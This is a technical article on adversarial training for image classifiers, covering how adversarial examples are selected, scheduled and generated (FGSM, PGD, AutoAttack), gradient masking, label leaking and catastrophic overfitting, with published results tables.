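# Design choices in adversarial training: how adversarial examples are selected, how often they are used, and how they are generated

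## What adversarial training does and where the three choices enter

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more robust by training it on inputs altered to make it fail. Such an input, altered within stated limits, is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it is called an attack. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph by at most 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it differently. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reprints the example, in which the label changes from panda at 57.7% confidence to gibbon at 99.3%.

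Adversarial training requires choosing which inputs to attack and how much weight to give each (selection), how often to use adversarial examples in training (frequency), and which attack to generate them with (generation).

An attack also needs a limit, because otherwise it could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make, measured in some norm. Under the L-infinity norm, which most of the experiments use, ε caps the change to each number in the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common budget is 8/255, so each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats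 poorly, but they argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### A linear example

A linear classifier with two input features shows how small changes add up. Its weights are (2, −1), so it computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, and it classifies the input (1, 1) correctly when the score is positive. The score for this input is 2 − 1 = 1. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.4 can change each feature by up to 0.4. It does the most damage by lowering the first feature, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative weight. The input becomes (0.6, 1.4), the score becomes 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the predicted label flips.

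The score fell by 0.4 × (2 + 1) = 1.2, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (their L1 norm). The same formula holds for any linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if an input has n numbers and the average absolute weight is m, the score can shift by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changes too small to see in any one of them can still add up to a large shift in the score.

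Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training cut the error to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough near any given input for the linear example to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this, finding that the networks it examined were more non-linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The linear example therefore explains why tiny changes accumulate but poorly describes how a real network behaves within the perturbation budget, which is one reason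 to use attacks that take several steps.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input and y its correct label, both drawn from the data D, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses.

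In the linear example, the inner solution is δ = (−0.4, +0.4). For the outer problem, suppose the model trains with logistic loss, under which an update adds a multiple of the training input to the weights when the score should be positive. If that multiple is one half, ordinary training on (1, 1) gives weights (2.5, −0.5), while adversarial training on (0.6, 1.4) gives (2.3, −0.3). Both models score the unaltered input at 2. A new attack with the same budget lowers the first model's score to 0.8 and the second's to 0.96. The second falls less because its weights have a smaller L1 norm (2.6 against 3). The gain is small after one update, but training repeats the update many thousands of times.

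Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues ran an attack from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found many different local maxima with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations. For the outer problem, a classical result called Danskin's theorem implies that computing the weight update at the worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

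Adversarial training in practice therefore only approximates the objective, in ways that depend on the three choices. The generation method determines how well the inner problem is solved. The objective also assumes that every input is attacked and weighted equally, so methods that attack only some inputs, or give some more weight, deliberately depart from it.

### Two basic attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size:

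$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each input number to raise the loss, and how quickly the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction. For the linear classifier above, FGSM finds the worst perturbation. For a curved loss, it can miss the worst perturbation because the gradient may change over the course of the step.

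Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The operator Πε moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 pixel scale.

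Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Training on PGD-10 therefore takes about eleven such pairs of passes per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. This is why people keep returning to FGSM, which takes only one step, although training on single-step attacks can fail badly.

### One training step

A training run repeats the following cycle.

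1. Draw a batch of labelled inputs from the training data.
2. Choose which of them to attack. The rule for choosing belongs to selection. The fraction chosen, called the adversarial share and written ρ, belongs to frequency.
3. Attack the chosen inputs, normally against the model's current weights. Generation enters here, with the type of attack, its budget, its number of steps and its starting point. So does part of frequency, because a run can compute new adversarial examples at every step or reuse old ones.
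4. Mix the altered inputs with the clean ones. An adversarial example can replace its original or join it in the batch, and this again affects how much of the training is adversarial.
5. Weight the losses. Selection returns at this point in a softer form, known as reweighting: instead of leaving an adversarial example out, the training loss counts it less.
6. Update the weights, and start again with the next batch.

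Steps 2 to 5 fit into one expression. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, split a batch B into an attacked subset A and a clean remainder. With a weight wᵢ for each adversarial example, which their own version leaves at 1, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\left[\sum_{i\in A} w_i\,L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in B\setminus A} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)\right]$$

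where λ sets how much the clean inputs count. Mądry and colleagues' method is the case in which A is the whole batch. Goodfellow and colleagues used a slightly different mixture, in which every input appears both clean and attacked, each at half weight. They remarked that the even split was their initial guess and that other values might work better.

The general procedure in Zhao and colleagues' survey also allows the attack to maximise a different loss from the one used in training and to target a different model.

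### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]$$

M is the number of test inputs and ŷ is the predicted label. Some researchers instead report the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For language models, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output.

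Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget. The perturbation δᵢ in the formula is the one the test attack found. If the attack fails, the input counts as robust even if a damaging perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

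More random testing won't reliably reveal a system's worst-case behavior. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Estimating worst-case performance, unlike average-case performance, therefore requires searching for failures instead of sampling at random, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the search works.

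### AutoAttack

More PGD steps don't always improve the search either. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in the usual test. The first is its fixed step size, with which the loss soon stops rising and further steps add little. The second is its use of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions.

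AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

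Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows three of their CIFAR-10 results, for the model of Mądry and colleagues, a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang, and k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues. Figures are percentages, measured at budgets of about 8/255.

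| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, score ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang's defence | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

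Wang and Zhang's model beats Mądry and colleagues' by about 20 points on the reported figures but loses by 17 under AutoAttack. A cross-entropy attack alone would never have revealed this reversal, even with a well-chosen step size.

### Gradient masking and adapted attacks

The third row of the table is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that a tiny change to the input therefore switches different units on and off, which makes the output jump. The gradient at any one point gives almost no information about the output a short distance away. The adversarial examples still exist, and Square Attack, which doesn't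 use gradients, found most of them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

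They also listed warning signs. Masking is likely if one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, if attacks without access to the model's gradients beat attacks that have it, or if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. It is also likely if a larger budget does not make more attacks succeed, or if an unlimited budget does not make every attack succeed. Passing these checks proves less than many researchers have assumed, because the list does not cover every case of masking and cannot serve as a conclusive test (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*).

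AutoAttack is also limited because it runs the same four attacks on every model. A stricter test uses an adapted attack, designed to break a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen published defences this way and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure, although nearly all the original papers had included adapted attacks. They concluded that this work cannot be automated. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows for this problem by listing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy known from any attack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

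### How a weak test flatters a training choice

Changing how adversarial examples are selected, scheduled or generated can raise measured robustness by making the model resist more perturbations, or by making it harder for one particular attack to search, for instance by inflating its output scores or distorting its gradients. Experiments that compare these choices using a weak test attack cannot distinguish the two effects.

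The risk is greatest when the test uses the same attack as the training. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a drop in error from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they both trained and tested the model on FGSM, so the result doesn't show how it would have performed against PGD. Adding adversarial training to another defence doesn't ensure robustness if the training attack is poor. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

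Small differences in robust accuracy call for caution even when the models are sound. Asante and colleagues report that attacking a well-chosen 20% of each batch gave 38.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 36.09% for attacking the whole batch, but they tested both only with PGD-50. Among the sounder models in Croce and Hein's evaluation, accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.3 and almost 5 points lower than originally reported. Some of that spread reflects how thoroughly the original papers had tested their models. Still, a lead of 2.4 points under PGD could shrink, vanish or grow under AutoAttack, and we can't tell which from the PGD result alone.

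## Training on single-step attacks, and why it can fail

One-step attacks save the most time on large datasets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using one-step attacks on half of each batch. Few people would use their method now, but they encountered most of the problems that later researchers tried to explain.

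### One-step attacks compared

Kurakin and colleagues tried several alternatives to FGSM, of which two replace the correct label in its formula with another:

$$\text{predicted label:}\quad x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, \hat{y})\big)$$

$$\text{least likely class:}\quad x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

Here ŷ is the label the model predicts for the clean image, and y_LL is the label to which it assigns the lowest probability. The second formula has a minus sign because the attack lowers the loss on a wrong label, which pulls the image towards that class. Another version picks the wrong class at random. The "fast entropy" attack makes the model's prediction as uncertain as possible, and two more attacks use the gradient itself instead of its sign. As controls, Kurakin and colleagues also trained on two kinds of random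 noise.

The table gives accuracy in percent after 90,000 training steps, with a test budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Trained on | Clean | Attacked, ε = 8 | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.8 | 37.9 | FGSM |
| FGSM | 74.9 | 85.3 | FGSM |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4 | 40.9 | FGSM |
| Fast entropy | 76.4 | 59.5 | FGSM |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4 | 76.5 | FGSM |
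| Step towards the least likely class | 76.3 | 76.2 | FGSM |
| Gradient scaled by its L2 norm | 76.8 | 26.4 | Least likely class |
| Gradient scaled by its L-infinity norm | 75.6 | 30.9 | Least likely class |
| Noise, random signs | 76.5 | 35.0 | FGSM |
| Noise, truncated normal | 76.6 | 31.8 | FGSM |

The models in the two scaled-gradient rows were tested differently, so their scores can't be compared with the 37.9% in the first row. In a separate, longer run, a model without adversarial training scored 27.2% against the step towards the least likely class. Compared with that, training on scaled gradients seems to have made very little difference. Noise didn't help either, as Goodfellow and colleagues also found on MNIST.

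It is odd that training on the predicted-label attack gave almost no protection, because that attack is identical to FGSM whenever the model classifies the clean image correctly, which happens about three-quarters of the time. Kurakin and colleagues recommended stepping towards the least likely class or a random one.

### Label leaking

The model trained on FGSM got the best score in the table, 85.3% on attacked images, but it classified only 74.9% of clean images correctly. This is a sign that the attack wasn't working, because an attack should make images harder to classify. After 150,000 steps the gap was similar, at 88.7% on attacked images and 76.6% on clean ones.

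Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation in one simple, predictable step, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the model can learn to use. They consider a label leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without it.

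The effect disappeared when they used attacks that ignore the true label. A model trained and tested on the step towards the least likely class scored 73.4% on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones. The effect also disappeared with attacks of many steps, presumably because their output is more varied. They went back to Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST model and found that it leaked too, but only 79 labels out of 10,000, few enough that ordinary errors could hide the effect. They advised against testing with FGSM in its original form and suggested using the predicted label instead of the true one.

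### Iterated attacks and random budgets

Preventing label leaking didn't make the models robust. The model trained on the step towards the least likely class kept 73.9% accuracy against that same step at ε = 16. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step 20 times with a step size of 1, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a model with no adversarial training. Under an iterated version of FGSM, the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the ordinary one (23.2% compared with 25.9%). Training on iterated attacks didn't help either, and they suspected that their models were too small. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded in training on iterated attacks on CIFAR-10.

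Kurakin and colleagues also observed that a model trained with a fixed ε became robust only at that ε. To address this, they drew a new ε for each training image. They used the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16, so small values were more common than large ones.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect, which they call epsilon overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on FGSM at 8/255 and tested it at other budgets. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255, 58.1% at 9/255 and 41.2% at 17/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at all these budgets. An FGSM perturbation of 3/255 caused far more errors than one of 5/255 in the same direction, so for many images the loss rises and then falls along the attack's path.

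### Catastrophic overfitting

That model had gone through catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training on single-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter identified and named this failure in *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020). *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which test robustness declines gradually.

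*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23 (the 23rd pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The loss surface around each image changes roughly as follows.

1. Early in training the loss is close to linear within the budget, so FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average PGD loss stayed within 5% of the average FGSM loss until the collapse.
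2. FGSM training checks the loss at only one point per image, a full step of size ε away. The model can lower the loss at that point without lowering it on the way there, and the surface starts to bend.
3. For some images, the FGSM example now has a lower loss than the clean image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few of them appear before the collapse. According to Teymourian and colleagues, training on them tends to bend the surface further.
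4. The bend becomes a bump close to the image. The gradient still points up the bump, but FGSM jumps over it and lands where the loss is low. The model is now training on examples that do it no harm.
5. PGD takes short steps, so it can stop on the bump, where the model misclassifies the image.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the original image, 3.0 halfway to the edge of the perturbation budget, and 0.1 at the edge. FGSM returns the example at the edge, so the model appears robust during training even though the halfway point has a much higher loss.

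Ordinary training curves therefore look healthy throughout. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the model every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Finer measurements showed that the main drop took only 75 batches. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack gave a short warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop. Anyone who checks the model only once per epoch will usually miss this warning.

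The images that the model classified with the smallest margin lost robustness first. About 16% of the initially robust images lost it at least 100 batches before the median image.

Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch, and they stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. This check can miss the collapse if the attack is too weak. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the model was losing its robustness to PGD-10.

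After robustness collapses, further training rarely restores it, and Pan's measurements suggest why. Pan kept a running average of the model's weights, which stayed robust when the current weights collapsed. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, robustness fell by 69–77%, but the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the model back towards robustness.

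This explains why the failure persists better than it explains why the failure starts. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead groups the failure with backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to respond to a trigger planted in its training data. This is consistent with label leaking, since an FGSM perturbation that carries a trace of the label could act as a trigger. The two explanations could both be right.

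### Random starts and step size

Wong and colleagues found that a small change often prevents the collapse. They start the attack at a random point η within the budget and then take one step of size α:

$$\delta = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$$

Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 depend heavily on the training attack's starting point and step size. They tested with PGD, using 50 steps and ten random restarts. All figures are percentages.

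| Training attack | Step size | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 8/255 | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
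| Same, stopped before the collapse | 16/255 | 70.93 | 40.38 |
| PGD-7 | – | 82.46 | 50.69 |

They concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their results support this when compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published. But the PGD-7 model they trained themselves with the same accelerated techniques, shown in the last row, scored 4.6 points higher than their best FGSM model.

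They trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of that difference comes from two general techniques: a learning rate that rises and then falls during training, and lower-precision arithmetic. With these techniques and the shorter run they allow, PGD-7 reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, about 280 times faster than the original code. Switching to a one-step attack made training 2.8 times faster again. On ImageNet, the method reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, at the much smaller budget of 2/255.

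Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it gives the model more varied perturbations. Without one, FGSM always changes each pixel value by exactly ε (or not at all), so the model may become robust only to changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD-10 to use only full-size changes during training. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD-10, so the variety isn't necessary, at least for multi-step attacks.

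They proposed instead that a random start works by making the perturbation shorter. Part of the step often cancels the starting noise, and the projection cuts off whatever leaves the budget. For an input with d numbers, they proved that the average length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this comes to about 7.1/255 times √d, compared with 8/255 times √d for plain FGSM. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the loss is nearly linear and FGSM is accurate. If a random start helps only by shortening the step, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work equally well, and it did. With training stopped early, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with a full step. The formula also fits the failure at 16/255 in the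 table above, because when α is 2ε, the perturbation is as long as in plain FGSM.

Shorter steps only raise the perturbation budget at which single-step training fails. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to a budget of 6/255, and FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start model's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

### Gradient alignment

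Since FGSM is exact for a linear loss, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close to linear a model's loss is within the budget. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point η nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

A value of 1 means the loss is linear within the budget, and a value near 0 means the two gradients are unrelated. The measure dropped sharply when their model collapsed. They also produced the failure in a network with a single convolutional layer, so the problem doesn't depend on having a deep network. One filter was enough to make the loss strongly non-linear near an image.

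Their remedy, GradAlign, trains the model to keep this alignment high. They report that, of the fast methods they compared, only GradAlign both avoided the collapse and stayed highly robust at large budgets. However, it needs extra gradient computations at every update, which offset some of the time that a one-step attack saves.

### Added noise

In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, a remedy that takes less compute. It starts from stronger noise and does not project the perturbation back into the budget. In the usual setting, the noise changes each pixel value by up to 2ε and the step adds another ε, so training perturbations can reach three times the test budget.

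Shorter perturbations can't fully explain why some methods avoid the collapse. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, an N-FGSM perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as a plain FGSM one. Yet Teymourian and colleagues trained with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saw no collapse, measuring 48.7% accuracy under PGD-10.

Teymourian and colleagues favour variety as the explanation, because a model can't lower the loss only at the points an attack reaches if those points keep changing. This is consistent with the experiment with full-size changes, since PGD-10 searches for high loss and may not need variety to find it. But their evidence is mixed. Their own method, SORA, combines random step sizes with a rule that shortens the step when the loss surface curves. It estimates the curvature by comparing the gradients before and after the step. The weight update already requires the second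 gradient, so the estimate adds almost no computation. They tested SORA's parts on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of tissue in nine classes. Removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the rule for shortening the step lowered it to 17.2%.

### How well the remedies work at the usual budget

Pan compared many fast methods at 8/255 under AutoAttack, taking the figures for existing methods from a published benchmark. The table shows average robust accuracy in percent.

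| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the best checkpoint from each run instead of the last one. The random-start score is an average over runs that vary widely on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

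Pan's method adds terms to the loss that keep the model's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. If accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method also replaces the weights with their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this reset collapsed, to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while none of the four runs with it did.

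Four runs are too few to show that the problem has gone away; Pan calculates that the result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset is also sensitive to timing. On one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by an epoch. The average had already deteriorated by then, and the model finished at 7.9%. The reset does not work for every method. With plain FGSM, the average drifts along with the weights, and the reset brought the model only to 38.3%, about what the benchmark already reports for FGSM.

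### Larger budgets and harder datasets

Collapse becomes more likely as the budget grows. Teymourian and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with four fast methods at budgets up to 16/255, and measured these accuracies (in percent) under PGD-10.

| Training method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 66.4 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 29.2 |
| SORA | 66.9 | 48.6 | 37.3 | 27.1 |
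| MultiGrad | 66.5 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| ATAS | 61.5 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 8.9 |

N-FGSM and SORA avoided the collapse at every budget, so a large budget doesn't by itself rule out one-step training, at least on CIFAR-10 up to 16/255. But clean accuracy fell sharply between the smallest and largest budgets, from 87.4% to 61.2% for N-FGSM and from 87.9% to 67.7% for SORA. PGD-10 is also a fairly weak test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-trained model reached 30.65% at 16/255 against a stronger attack with 50 steps and ten restarts, so the one-step methods probably still trail multi-step training there by more than the table shows.

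Whether single-step training fails can depend more on the dataset than on the perturbation budget. On PathMNIST, at the usual budget of 8/255, N-FGSM had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA had 35.5%. Teymourian and colleagues tried other N-FGSM settings and found that halving the step size raised its accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST to 37.1% but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. GradAlign did worse on PathMNIST, where its accuracy stayed below 9% at all five strengths they tried.

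The regulariser against abnormal adversarial examples has a similar record. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that it effectively eliminates catastrophic overfitting. But in Teymourian and colleagues' tests, the method scored 1.9% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST. In the benchmark figures that Pan reproduces, a variant of it averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points.

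SORA avoided collapse on every dataset its developers tried, using the same settings throughout, but it is new and they ran the comparison themselves. The older methods may need several attempts to avoid a collapse on an unfamiliar dataset. Pan's method takes 1.05 hours per run and multi-step PGD training takes about two, so a single failed run cancels the time saved.

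## Training on multi-step attacks and on several kinds of attack

A multi-step attack such as PGD can find high-loss points that FGSM's single step misses, so people still use PGD when robustness matters more than speed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) describes training on a ten-step attack as common practice on CIFAR-10. But PGD only searches within the limits it is given, so a model trained on small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. Some methods therefore train on several kinds of attack at once.

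### How the PGD settings work together

Suppose an attack can change a single colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the loss peaks when the value has risen by 4 and is lower again at 8. PGD with a step size of 2 might start from a random increase of 1. It moves to 3 and then to 5, where the gradient has changed sign, so it alternates between 3 and 5 until it runs out of steps. A smaller step size would end closer to the peak but take more steps to get there.

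If the loss kept rising instead, the change would grow from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the projection would bring it back to 8. Under the L-infinity norm, projection clips each change to the range from −8 to 8. The altered image must also remain valid, as Zhao and colleagues specify, so a pixel that is already white can only get darker.

An attack can travel no farther than the step size multiplied by the number of steps. A random start can lie anywhere between −8 and 8, so the attack may have to travel 16 to reach the opposite edge. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, which cover 14, enough from most starting points. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of 2, which cover 20, enough from all of them. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Those steps cover 0.4, which is more than the average distance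 from a random start to a given edge (0.3) but less than the longest (0.6).

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a batch, because each image gets a new random start every time training returns to it. Restarts matter more in testing. Against a 40-step attack, their MNIST model's accuracy was 93.2% with one starting point and 90.4% with 20. Against a 100-step attack, it was 91.8% with one starting point and 89.3% with 20.

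### When the worst perturbation gives a useful update

Mądry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem to argue that training on the worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Write φ(θ) for that loss on one image, the inner maximum of the min-max objective. For a small change to the weights in a direction h, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes:

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^* \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

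Here S*(θ) is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, the worst-case loss changes exactly as the loss at that perturbation does, so a small enough update that lowers either loss also lowers the other.

Mądry and colleagues also claimed that when several perturbations all produce the highest loss, the gradient at any one of them still gives an update that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the update raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

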